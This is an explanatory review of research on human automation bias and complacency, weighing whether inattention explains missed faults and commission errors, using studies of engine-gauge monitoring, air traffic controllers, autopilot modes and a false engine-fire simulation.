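# Does inattention explain automation bias? Missed faults, and errors by people who checked properly

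## Automation bias and the claim that inattention causes it

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. It can lead to omission errors, which are failures to act on a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a driver goes past a large sign for the right motorway exit because the navigation system's map is out of date and the system gives no instruction to take the exit. It can also lead to commission errors, in which people follow an aid's advice or alarm although it is wrong. A driver makes this kind of error by following the system's instruction to turn left into a street with a no-entry sign.

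In both cases the driver could have caught the mistake by verification, which means checking an aid's output against independent information before acting on it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count an error as automation bias only if such information was available. On their account, a pilot who follows a bad instruction when nothing on the instruments contradicts it has made an error but shows no bias. They also require that a person trained for the job could recognise the evidence as contradictory with reasonable effort.

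The usual explanation for both errors is that people with a good aid stop attending to everything else. This is plausible and has a lot of evidence behind it, but it doesn't easily account for a driver who looks straight at the no-entry sign and turns left anyway.

### Two ideas with separate histories

The term "automation bias" comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked on pilots' decisions in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues used it for omission and commission errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The idea belongs to the psychology of judgement, which treats people as "cognitive misers" who put as little mental effort into a decision as they can.

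This definition includes a cause. If the bias consists in replacing vigilance with a shortcut, then inattention explains it almost by definition, and it is hard to see what experiment could show otherwise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* implies a different cause. It describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which suggests a person who has the information but gives it too little weight. A definition that leaves the mechanism open, like the one in the opening sentence above, is safer when the mechanism is in dispute.

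In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this work, Skitka tried to test two explanations of commission errors against each other. People might act before checking the other sources ("short-circuited analysis"), or they might register the evidence against the aid but give it too little weight ("discounting"). She gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each source was. Averaged over all their choices, the students showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in her earlier flight simulations came from a failure to check, and that omission and commission errors are both fundamentally problems of vigilance.

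A pencil-and-paper task is limited evidence for such a large conclusion. The students had both readings in front of them, had nothing else to do and knew the odds. A busy pilot might not weigh the gauges as fairly as they did. In one scenario, some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, which the average did not show. Skitka's data also show that in two of the three scenarios, under some conditions, students tended to side with whichever source recommended doing something. Wrong advice in the flight simulations was usually advice to act, so a preference for acting may explain some of the commission errors there without inattention or discounting.

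Another of her experiments is hard to reconcile with a single root cause. Students whom she had warned about both kinds of error made fewer commission errors, 2.6 out of a possible 6 compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but the warning had no detectable effect on omission errors. One possible reason is that people remember to check advice when they receive it, but have no such reminder when the system gives none. Even if so, the two kinds of error seem to respond to different things.

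The term "complacency", by contrast, came up in accident investigations. It ordinarily means a kind of smugness, and *Complacency*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, defines it as self-satisfaction together with unawareness of danger. The article also reports the criticism that complacency is a "folk model", which replaces one broad term with another and only seems to explain the accident.

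Researchers define complacency by behaviour. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes it as sub-optimal monitoring of an automated system. The paper reports that most definitions require a person who monitors automation, monitoring below some normative rate, and a failure of performance as a result. Complacency is thus monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires, so that its faults can be missed. Without a stated standard, the term would be just an insult. Looking less often at a machine that rarely fails is sensible, so an operator who checks a gauge every thirty seconds is complacent only if somebody can say why it should have been every ten.

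Automation bias and complacency overlap. Mosier and Skitka counted omission errors as automation bias, whereas Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguished the two by the aid's mistake: wrong advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice exposes complacency. The meaning of "omission error" also varies. Merritt and colleagues define it as failing to act on an accurate signal, which would cover a driver who ignores a correct instruction. Most writers on automation bias keep the older sense, in which the aid itself has missed the problem.

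### The 2010 model

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both complacency and automation bias. They argued that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention "playing a central role". Their step-by-step model is the fullest version of the claim that inattention causes these errors.

The 2010 model begins with a person's readiness to rely on the aid, called complacency potential. This readiness depends partly on the system, for instance on how reliable it is and how much of the decision it takes over. People rely more readily on an aid that recommends a specific action than on one that only helps with the analysis. Readiness also depends on the person, including their attitudes to technology and confidence in their own skill, and on their experience with the aid. Merritt and colleagues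 use the same term for a general tendency to be complacent across many situations. In the 2010 model, the readiness applies to a particular system, so the same driver might rely heavily on the navigation system and double-check every reading from the fuel gauge.

Workload turns a readiness to rely on automation into inattention. When other tasks compete for attention, the operator tends to take it from the task that the automation seems to be handling. The operator then looks at the raw information less often, or looks selectively at what the aid has pointed out. People who had to watch engine gauges while doing other work behaved much like this. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, both novices and experts show complacency, and simple practice does not remove it.

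Reduced attention causes no errors while the automation is working correctly. A driver who has stopped reading road signs, for example, arrives just as punctually as one who reads them all, as long as the navigation system is right. An error follows only when the automation fails. The person makes an omission error if the automation fails to report something, and a commission error if it gives bad advice. Reduced attention can therefore last for months without affecting anyone's performance, so experimenters have to arrange failures in order to study it.

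The last step leads back to the first. Each trip on which the aid works and the driver does not check strengthens the habit of not checking, while a failure that the driver notices weakens it. Because a very reliable aid seldom fails, its user has few chances to correct the habit and is poorly prepared for the rare occasion when the aid is wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues class the 2010 review as an "overtrust" account because Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency and automation bias as responses that overtrust induces. This is compatible with an attention account if trust affects attention and attention then affects errors. But trust could also produce an error directly. A driver who trusts the navigation system enough may read the no-entry sign carefully and conclude that it is out of date.

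Later findings have raised doubts about the workload step. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias in people with only one task, such as interpreting a heart tracing with a computer's help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, discusses the suggestion that the complexity of verifying an output may itself contribute. The earlier work it reviews on time pressure is inconclusive, since some experimenters found that people in a hurry relied more on automation and others found that they relied on it less. The bias found in people with a single task means that competing work cannot be the only thing that turns reliance into error. It does not refute the attentional account, because a person with a single task can still be inattentive.

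Parasuraman and Manzey put two limits on their model. It applies to users who could have checked the aid, not to those who lack the knowledge to do so. A trainee who accepts a wrong diagnosis because she cannot read the scan, for example, has not stopped paying attention. Parasuraman and Manzey also offered the model for many forms of automation bias, not all. People tend to drop both limits when they summarise the theory as "automation bias is inattention". In the review's abstract, they write more carefully that automation bias "also depends on attentional processes" like those in complacency, and the word "also" leaves room for other causes.

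### Three routes to a commission error

Commission errors best show why an account of automation bias must allow for more than one cause. A person can come to follow wrong advice in three ways despite having the contrary evidence at hand, and any of the three could explain the error of the driver at the no-entry sign.

- **Information not consulted.** The driver hears "turn left" and turns, without looking for a sign. A partial check belongs here too, if the driver looks at the traffic and never at the sign.
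- **Information consulted but not processed.** The driver's eyes rest on the sign, and it fails to register. The name for this is looking without seeing, or inattentional blindness.
- **Information understood but discounted.** The driver reads the sign, knows what it means, and decides that the navigation system is more likely to be right.

Jovchevski and colleagues use a simpler division. Operators show "weak" automation bias when they follow the aid without consulting the evidence, and "strong" automation bias when they follow it despite being aware of the evidence. The distinction suits their purpose of deciding what the operator has done wrong, which is neglect in the weak case and undue deference in the strong one. Looking without seeing does not fit neatly into either category, because the driver consulted the sign but was never aware of what it showed.

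The term "discounting" implies that a person gave evidence too little weight, but siding with a machine against one's own reading is sometimes right. Jovchevski and colleagues address the objection that people who abandon a correct judgement may simply have had little confidence in it, which would make their deference rational. They answer that overtrust depends on what the system can actually do, whatever the user's confidence. In their example, a loan officer hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, then defers to a scoring system even though he knows its data contain too few people with this applicant's kind of income. The answer works in this case because the officer knows about the flaw. It is harder for an experimenter to apply, because calling a choice "discounting" requires some independent idea of how much weight the evidence deserved.

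*Stuck on Suggestions* uses a measure from earlier medical research. The experimenter records a person's judgement before the aid gives its own, then counts how often the person abandons a correct answer for the aid's wrong one. People who switch in this way had enough information to be right, but the count alone cannot distinguish excessive trust from ordinary doubt.

### What an experimenter can observe

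Eye trackers and logs of mouse clicks record overt attention, meaning where a person looks or which information they open. Covert attention is the mental processing of what is in view, which no camera records directly. A person can withdraw it while their eyes stay in place, as when they reach the bottom of a page with no idea what was on it.

The standard of adequate monitoring therefore concerns only overt behaviour. A person meets it by consulting all the information needed to detect the aid's error, in time to act, whether or not they understand that information. Someone who monitored adequately did not fail to look, as the driver who never looked at the sign did, but may still have looked without seeing, or seen the information and discounted it. Some operators of a simulated spacecraft life-support system checked everything and still followed wrong advice. Researchers disagree about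 whether failing to register what one is looking at counts as a failure of attention, and how much the attentional theory can explain depends heavily on the answer.

Missed signals need another pair of terms, from signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether something is there. Sensitivity is how well a person tells signals from non-signals. The response criterion is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a signal. Let H be the proportion of real faults that an inspector reports, and F the proportion of sound items that the inspector wrongly reports as faulty. If z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then in the simplest version of the theory:

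sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An inspector who reports 84% of faults and 16% of sound items has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 and a criterion (c) of 0. Suppose the inspector is then given an aid that is nearly always right. Faults that the aid has not flagged come to seem unlikely, so the inspector wants stronger evidence before reporting one, and the figures drop to 50% of faults and 2% of sound items. The criterion has risen to about 1, but d′ is still about 2, so the inspector can tell faulty items from sound ones as well as before. Expectation caused the extra misses in this example, which could not be determined from a count of missed faults alone. A fall in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because both withdrawn attention and poor eyesight lower it.

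An error count alone is therefore compatible with nearly any explanation. People who follow a faulty aid may not have looked at the evidence, may have looked without taking it in, or may have taken it in and overruled it. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter needs to know what people looked at, what they took in and how they interpreted it.

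## Engine gauges: missed faults when people have other work to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that busy people monitor automation badly. The study recorded little more than an error count, but the count was informative because the researchers varied what else people had to do while they watched the automation.

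Forty people took part in the two experiments. They used a flight simulation based on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simplified cockpit tasks that NASA developed for laboratory research and that non-pilots can learn. In the tracking task, a person uses a joystick to keep a drifting marker in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they switch pumps on and off to hold two tanks at a target level. In the monitoring task, they watch gauges that show the temperature and pressure of two engines. A pointer outside its normal range means a malfunction.

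In the first experiment, people did the tracking and fuel management by hand while automation handled the gauges. When a pointer went out of range, the automation usually put it back. When it failed to, the person had to notice and correct the fault, and missing it counted as an omission error.

The automation's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it dealt with, stayed constant for some people through four half-hour sessions. For others it switched between a high and a low level every ten minutes. People detected 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, the gauges were the only task, and people detected nearly every failure whether or not the reliability varied.

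People who could not make out the pointers, or did not know what a displaced one meant, would have missed faults in the second experiment too. Removing the tracking and fuel tasks eliminated nearly all the misses, so those tasks must have been using something people needed to monitor the gauges, most likely attention. This matches the workload step in the 2010 model, in which busy people take attention from whatever the automation seems to be handling.

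The second experiment also limits how much expectation can explain by itself. If people missed faults only because they had come to think them unlikely, they should also have missed them when they had nothing else to do. Expectation could still contribute when people have other work. Someone with a single task can look at an ambiguous pointer until they are sure of the reading, whereas a busy person has to decide from a glimpse. A strong belief that the automation is handling everything might then lead them to conclude that nothing is wrong.

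Both experiments simulated many faults, which is unrealistic for an engine. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) reports an experiment in which the automation failed only once. About half of the people who were doing several tasks missed the failure. Participants had no earlier failure to learn from, much like a pilot whose automation has worked for months.

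Workload also mattered in a different simulation. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people watch three automated displays at once, under low and high workload. Participants detected fewer automation failures under high workload. They also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, which at least draw attention to something a person can check.

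It is less clear why constant reliability is so harmful. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that trust rises and falls as the automation succeeds and fails, so people whose automation had periods of poor reliability never settled into relying on it. However, they reported no measure of trust, and they found no significant difference between people whose automation was constantly good and those whose automation was constantly poor. If people stop watching automation because its good performance has led them to trust it, those with constantly poor automation should have kept watching.

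Foroughi and colleagues also found that reliability made little difference. Their three displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, yet people looked at each about equally, and detection was much the same on all three. The researchers take this to mean that people trust or distrust the system as a whole. It could also mean that people never worked out which displays were more reliable.

### Gauges in the line of sight

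The simplest attentional explanation is that busy people do not look at the gauges. The gauges are usually at the edge of the screen, away from the tracking window. To check them, a person has to look away from the drifting marker for a moment, and might put this off for too long. If that is the whole problem, a better layout should fix it.

Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. Twelve people with no pilot training did the same three tasks over two days. The automation stayed at 87.5% reliability for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. As before, people monitored poorly when reliability was constant but not when it varied. The remaining difference between the groups suggests that the new layout did not solve the problem, although six people per group is very few.

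Even a gauge in the centre of the screen can be some distance from the marker that a person is following. Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, removed most of that distance by laying the gauges over the tracking display. People watching the marker then had the gauges in central vision, but they still missed the automation's failures.

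Together the two studies show that inconvenient gauge placement is not the only reason people miss faults. The overlay also suggests that people can miss a fault without looking elsewhere on the screen. Parasuraman and Manzey treat this as evidence that the relevant attention is partly covert, since a person can follow the marker and fail to process a pointer in the same place.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the overlay leaves some doubt. The eye sees fine detail only in a patch about as wide as a thumb at arm's length, so a person looking at the marker could still have a pointer just outside that patch, where a small displacement is harder to see. The clutter of overlaid displays could also make the gauges harder to read. Clutter alone would not explain the original effect, because people missed faults when the gauges had their own clear space.

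Results with the overlay also don't show how people use the ordinary layout. People might look at the gauges without noticing a fault when the overlay makes looking effortless, but check them too rarely in the ordinary layout, where looking takes effort. They could also miss a fault because they see a pointer out of range and assume that the automation will correct it. The automation normally does, so at a glance a real failure can look just like the start of a routine correction.

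### How often a person ought to look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missed faults don't prove poor monitoring. Nobody can look at everything all the time, so even a person who checks every instrument as often as they ideally should will miss some faults that come and go between checks.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a fault stays visible for 10 seconds and then clears. The tracking and fuel tasks are so demanding that the best anyone can do is to look at the gauges once every 30 seconds. Faults arrive at random moments, and the person reports every fault that they look at. Each fault then has a 10 in 30 chance of being visible at the moment of a look:

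proportion detected = 10 / 30 ≈ 33%

The person misses two thirds of the faults without a single lapse. Someone who looked every 12 seconds would detect 10 / 12, or about 83%. These detection rates happen to be close to the 33% and 82% that Parasuraman and colleagues reported. Looking every 30 seconds instead of every 12 would therefore be enough to produce their whole effect, but we can't tell from the detection rates whether people actually looked at either interval.

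The example depends on faults being brief, as they were in the experiments. In the replication described below, a pointer that nobody corrected went back to normal after 10 seconds. If faults lasted until somebody dealt with them, most of these misses would become delays of up to half a minute. Such a delay could be harmless with a slow fuel leak but disastrous with an engine fire.

Moray and Inagaki propose working out how often a person ought to look at the automation and comparing that with how often they do. By this standard, only someone who looks less often than the optimum is complacent. Moray and Inagaki write that calling behaviour complacent without such a standard is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. In a 2003 article, Moray added the opposite fault, scepticism, which is looking at reliable automation more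 often than its reliability warrants.

The objection is right about what a miss rate can prove, but it is weaker against a comparison between groups. People whose automation had constant reliability missed far more faults than people whose automation had variable reliability, though both groups had the same screen and the same competing tasks. The objection can explain this difference only if the best rate of looking was lower for the constant group. That is possible if their automation failed less often, but in the 1993 study the people with constantly poor automation also did badly, and they had the most failures to find.

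The optimum is hard to calculate in a multi-task simulation because it depends on how serious a missed fault is compared with a moment's inattention to the tracking. Experimenters who later used a simulated spacecraft life-support system avoided much of this difficulty by defining in advance which readings a person had to consult.

### The replication with an eye tracker

Parasuraman and colleagues had watched people's eyes informally on video and seen no systematic difference between the groups. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the first experiment with an eye tracker that recorded gaze 30 times a second. They assigned 24 participants to four groups of six. After ten minutes of training, each person worked through four half-hour sessions, divided into twelve ten-minute blocks in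 total.

Every block contained 16 malfunctions. At 87.5% reliability, the automation corrected 14 and left 2 for the person to find. At 56.25%, it corrected 9 and left 7. Reliability stayed constant for two groups, high for one and low for the other. The other two groups alternated between the levels, one starting high and the other low. People had 10 seconds to catch each malfunction the automation missed, and the experimenters did not tell them when they had missed one.

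People whose automation had constantly high reliability detected fewer failures than any other group and left longer gaps between looks at the gauges. Across all groups, longer gaps went with poorer detection; the correlation was −0.57, which means the gaps account for about a third of the variation in detection. The 189 readings came from only 24 people, so the correlation is less precise than it seems, but it is direct evidence that overt attention matters in this task. The informal video probably failed to show a real difference.

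The change in the gaps over time fits the standard account less well. For people with constantly reliable automation, the gaps grew over the first three blocks, as they should if each uneventful minute strengthens the habit of not checking. From the fourth block, they shrank towards those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson regard this as evidence against complacency, which should get worse with long exposure to reliable automation.

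The fourth block was also the first block of the second session. At the end of the first session, the experimenters had asked everyone to rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing each task. The question about trust was a fairly strong hint that the automation might fail, and the questionnaire may have prompted some of the extra looking. Bagheri and Jamieson suggest a different reason, which is that people with constantly reliable automation knew it was imperfect yet saw few failures, so they may have suspected that they were missing some. These people tended to have the least confidence in their own monitoring, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

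Bagheri and Jamieson report that this change in looking did not show up in the detection results. If people looked more often but caught no more faults, then infrequent looking was not the only reason they missed them. However, a group of six people with two failures each had only 12 failures to detect in a block, so a modest recovery in detection could easily have gone unnoticed.

Trust was not a simple explanation either. The four groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the automation, but the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real difference, so this is weak evidence that trust was equal. People who trusted the automation more looked at the gauges less often (a correlation of 0.34 between trust and the length of the gaps between looks) and detected fewer failures (−0.39). Both correlations are in the direction the 2010 model predicts.

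The people who looked at the gauges less often did not do detectably better at tracking or fuel management. Singh and colleagues had also found no trade-off between the tasks. This counts somewhat against the idea that attention moves from the gauges to the manual work, because the extra attention should improve that work. The tasks may have been too easy, or the scores too coarse, to show a gain. People may also not have used the spare attention for anything in particular.

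The replication's results differ most from those of 1993 for the people whose automation was constantly poor. In the replication, they detected failures about as well as the people with variable automation. The table shows the results and the number of failures each schedule left for a person to find over the two hours.

| Group | Malfunctions corrected | Failures left to find | Detection, 1993 | Detection, 2004 |
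|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 87.5% | 24 | Poor | Poor |
| Constant low | 56.25% | 84 | Poor | Good |
| Variable | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 54 | Good | Good |

In the 2004 results, only the group with the fewest failures to find did badly. These people may have come to expect few failures, and so looked less often or needed stronger evidence before reacting. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that the failure rate isn't a sufficient explanation, because people with variable automation did better even in blocks where their automation was just as reliable. But nobody told those people when a reliable block had started. They had recently seen, or were about to see, a block with seven failures, and could easily have carried their expectations from one block to the next.

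The 1993 results do not fit that explanation, because people who had 84 failures to find did as badly as people who had 24. The problem in that experiment seems to have been that reliability never varied. Bagheri and Jamieson could not obtain every detail of the original procedure, and they suspect that a difference in procedure explains why their results differed. The experiment by Singh and colleagues cannot settle the matter, because it had no group with constantly low reliability. Until someone settles it, the familiar claim that reliable automation makes people complacent has better support than the claim that unvarying automation does.

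Bagheri and Jamieson also took up Moray and Inagaki's challenge to define an optimum. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they assigned penalties to the ways a person could divide their looks among the three tasks, and calculated the strategy with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, although a machine that seldom fails would seem to need less watching. The result is plausible if a look does almost no harm to the tracking task and a miss is serious, because a person should then look at least once every 10 seconds whether a block contains two failures or seven. If looks did more harm or misses were less serious, the result might not hold.

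By this standard, the people with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. Bagheri and Jamieson decline to call them complacent because their monitoring strategy became more efficient over time. That seems too generous. If complacency means sub-standard monitoring, a person who looks less often than the optimum for the first half hour is complacent during that time, even if they improve later. The improvement is evidence against complacency that only grows, but the definition doesn't require it to grow.

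### Learning not to respond

The theories so far propose that people attend less, but they explain little about how a few uneventful minutes cause this. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000) offered a mechanism based on learning. A connectionist model is a computer simulation made of simple connected units. Experience strengthens some connections and weakens others, so the model's responses come to depend on what has happened before.

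According to this idea, when a person runs the gauges by hand, pressing a key in response to a displaced pointer strengthens the link between the two. When the gauges are automated, the automation corrects any pointer that goes out of range and the person does nothing. Each time, the person practices not responding to a displaced pointer. By the time the automation fails to correct one, the person has just had a long run of this practice.

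The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the advantage of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally handing the automated task back to the person. That benefit follows from the mechanism because manual work gives the person fresh practice in responding. A different age group might learn at a different rate, and experimenters have compared younger and older adults on the same task battery.

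Farrell and Lewandowsky already knew the pattern their model had to match, so the match shows only that its mechanism could have produced the results. A model in which attention to the gauges declines might match them equally well. Their explanation is still a useful rival to the attentional one, because a person who has learned not to respond could look straight at a displaced pointer, notice it and leave it alone, without any inattention.

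An eye tracker could help to separate the two explanations. If people's attention has gone elsewhere, most missed faults should begin and end without the person looking at the gauge. If people have learned not to respond, many missed faults should include a look at the gauge while the pointer was out of range. Bagheri and Jamieson reported the average time between looks at the gauges, which does not show whether people looked during a fault.

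## Air traffic controllers and pilots: where they looked and what they missed

In the engine-gauge replication, people who looked at the gauges less often caught fewer faults, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as being more tired or less skilled. Metzger and Parasuraman reduced this problem in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005) by comparing people with themselves.

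The participants were experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers, whose job includes spotting conflicts, or pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. They handled simulated traffic, sometimes by hand and sometimes with a tool that warned them of conflicts. The tool failed to warn them of one conflict, and the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less with the tool than when they worked by hand, while those who detected it had not looked less.

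Suppose one controller looks at the radar 30 times a minute when working manually and 20 times with the tool, while a colleague looks 20 times a minute either way. Comparing the two while they use the tool would show no difference. Comparing each with their own manual work shows that only the first looks less often with the tool. Skill, eyesight and a generally slow scan are the same in both conditions, so they can't have caused the change.

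This is the strongest eye-movement evidence for the inattention account, and it comes from professionals, but it doesn't prove that looking less caused the misses. The controllers chose how much to look, and whatever led some to look less may also have affected how they treated what they saw. A controller who has come to expect a warning for every conflict will probably look less often and also want stronger evidence before deciding that two aircraft are in trouble. An experimenter could separate these two effects by controlling how much controllers look, for instance by hiding the radar for part of the time.

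The two imaginary controllers also had the same number of chances to see the conflict. If only the first one misses it, too few looks can't fully explain the miss. Looking less often than one's own baseline is good evidence of relying on the tool, but weaker evidence of lacking the information.

Controllers may also search less for reasons other than complacency. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain incidents over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft came too close although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that examining the conflicts a tool proposes may leave controllers less time to find others.

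### Pilots who looked at the autopilot's mode

An airliner's autopilot has many modes, and the active mode determines how the aircraft climbs, levels off or descends. A short label on the main flight display shows which mode is active. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots to find out whether they kept track of the active mode.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a simulator study whose analysis had just begun. Mumaw wanted to know whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan the displays badly or because they don't know what to expect of the system. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a simulated hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the second pilot. Air traffic control changed the runway, cruising altitude and speed, so the pilots had to keep reconfiguring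 the automation. The researchers also altered a mode label three times to see whether the pilot would notice. After the flight, each pilot took a test of how well they understood the automation.

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, a later paper by Mumaw and Billman, contains the most useful numbers. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT, a mode that holds altitude even when the aircraft reaches its planned point of descent. To descend on schedule, a pilot had to change to VNAV PTH, which follows the planned vertical path. Only four of the 20 pilots had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it.

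So at most seven of the 16 failures can be due to never looking at the label. Sarter and colleagues did find that pilots generally watched the mode display far less than basic flight information, and that they often failed to verify their own mode selections or notice automatic changes. But a rule to look at the mode label more often would not obviously have helped the nine who had already looked.

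Mumaw and Billman leave open whether those nine failed to take in the label or read it correctly without knowing that it meant the aircraft would stay level. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not understand why, which makes it unlikely that they had understood the label and decided to overrule it. Sarter and colleagues attributed the breakdowns partly to gaps in pilots' understanding of complex modes and partly to displays that make the automation's behaviour hard to observe.

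Poor understanding is a different cause from the three routes to a commission error described earlier. A pilot who reads "VNAV ALT" and thinks it permits a descent has consulted the information, processed it and not discounted it. The 2010 attentional model applies only to people who know enough to check the aid, so it doesn't cover this pilot. It might still cover a pilot who knew the modes well but looked at the label without taking it in. The figure of nine probably includes both kinds of case, and separating them would require comparing each pilot's answers on the knowledge test with their eye movements.

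The artificial labels are also hard to interpret, because a pilot could notice a change and reasonably leave it alone if the aircraft went on flying normally. The VNAV ALT event is better evidence because the mode was real and had consequences.

Even an obvious consequence may not help much. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (2007) had 12 airline pilots fly landing approaches in a simulator. On one approach, an experimenter triggered the wrong autopilot mode and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten pilots did not notice the rapid descent until they were well off the intended path. They had the ordinary instruments and a head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's view through the windscreen. As with the overlaid gauges, having the information in front of them did not ensure that people used it. We don't know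 where the pilots were looking, so we can't say at which step they failed.

Accident investigators have the same problem but tend to express more confidence. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, quotes the 1994 view of the US National Transportation Safety Board that inadequate monitoring lay behind more than 80% of accidents. An international review examined 24 crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground, and blamed poor monitoring for half of them. Yet Sarter writes that data on how pilots monitor are still limited, and Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, calls scientific knowledge of the subject scarce.

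Sarter uses the UK Civil Aviation Authority's definition of monitoring, which includes interpreting information as well as observing it. By that definition, all 16 pilots who kept the wrong mode monitored inadequately. The investigators' figures may well be right, but they aren't evidence that the crews failed to look.

### The false engine fire

The best-known commission errors by professional pilots come from the flight-simulator study in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) defined automation bias. The participants flew airliners with computerised cockpits. When the automation failed without an alert, they missed the problem up to 55% of the time. Every pilot also shut down an engine after a false message warned of a fire, although there were no other indications of one.

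Afterwards, 67% of them remembered signs of a fire that had not been there. According to the study's abstract, pilots were likely to "erroneously 'remember' the presence of expected cues" when they described how they had made their decisions.

The simplest interpretation is that the pilots acted on the warning without checking it, and later filled in their memories with what a fire normally looks like. People asked about a familiar kind of event tend to report its usual details along with what they saw. If so, inattention caused the error, and the false memory was a by-product.

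But a pilot could also have looked at the engine instruments and misread them. Someone who has just read that an engine is on fire expects to see a high temperature, and a quick glance at a normal reading might not correct that expectation. The pilot's memory would then be false because of the misreading, even though they accurately remembered what they thought they saw. Looking more would help only if the pilot also looked more carefully.

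It's also possible that the pilots saw the normal readings, trusted the warning more, and then forgot those readings when explaining their decision. They would then have discounted the contrary evidence and later reconstructed their reasoning in a way that made the decision look better supported than it was.

The recollections can't show which of these is right. Mumaw and Billman point out that answers given after a flight depend on memory as well as awareness. They describe an alternative in which the experimenter briefly hides the display and asks the pilot for the current value. If a pilot is stopped while shutting down the engine and wrongly reports a high temperature, the pilot probably misperceived it, but might be guessing. A pilot who answers "I don't know" probably hasn't checked. False recall also occurred among operators of the simulated spacecraft life-support system.

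About a third of the pilots shut the engine down but remembered no false signs, so the error doesn't depend on the false memory. Because every pilot made the error, the experimenters could not compare their memories with those of pilots who kept the engine running. If false memories had been just as common among such pilots, they would have done little to explain why the others shut it down.

The preference for acting that Skitka found in her written scenarios could explain some of the shutdowns without any of these failures. When students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor that might be overheating, the preference was much stronger if leaving it running could release harmful radioactivity. A pilot with a fire warning faces a similar choice, and may shut down the engine while still unsure whether there is a fire. The preference doesn't explain why so many pilots later recalled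 extra evidence, unless they felt a need to justify what they had done.

### Gauges that were always right

The pilots' errors lack a baseline for how often people would have missed the same problems without automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) provided such a baseline, using 80 students and a simple flight simulation. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details.

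The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid, which was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

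Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. (Skitka's discussion gives their accuracy on these events as 65%, which doesn't match the 59% implied by her average.) Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The events were therefore easy to see and understand, and having the aid caused people to miss them. Poor eyesight, ignorance and general sloppiness can't explain the difference, since they were presumably as common among the unaided students.

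The experiment and the controllers' eye movements both support the inattention account. Metzger and Parasuraman recorded where the controllers looked but didn't control it. Skitka and colleagues decided which students had the aid, so they could show that it caused omissions, but they didn't record where the students looked. The students might have stopped looking at the gauges, or they might have learned to treat the announcement as the signal to press a button, so that a gauge in the red zone no longer prompted them to act. Farrell and Lewandowsky's learning model predicts the second pattern.

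Students made commission errors on an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. Only one student made none, and 23% followed all six. A commission error could be as simple as pressing a button for a gauge in the red zone when the gauge, on the same screen, showed a normal reading.

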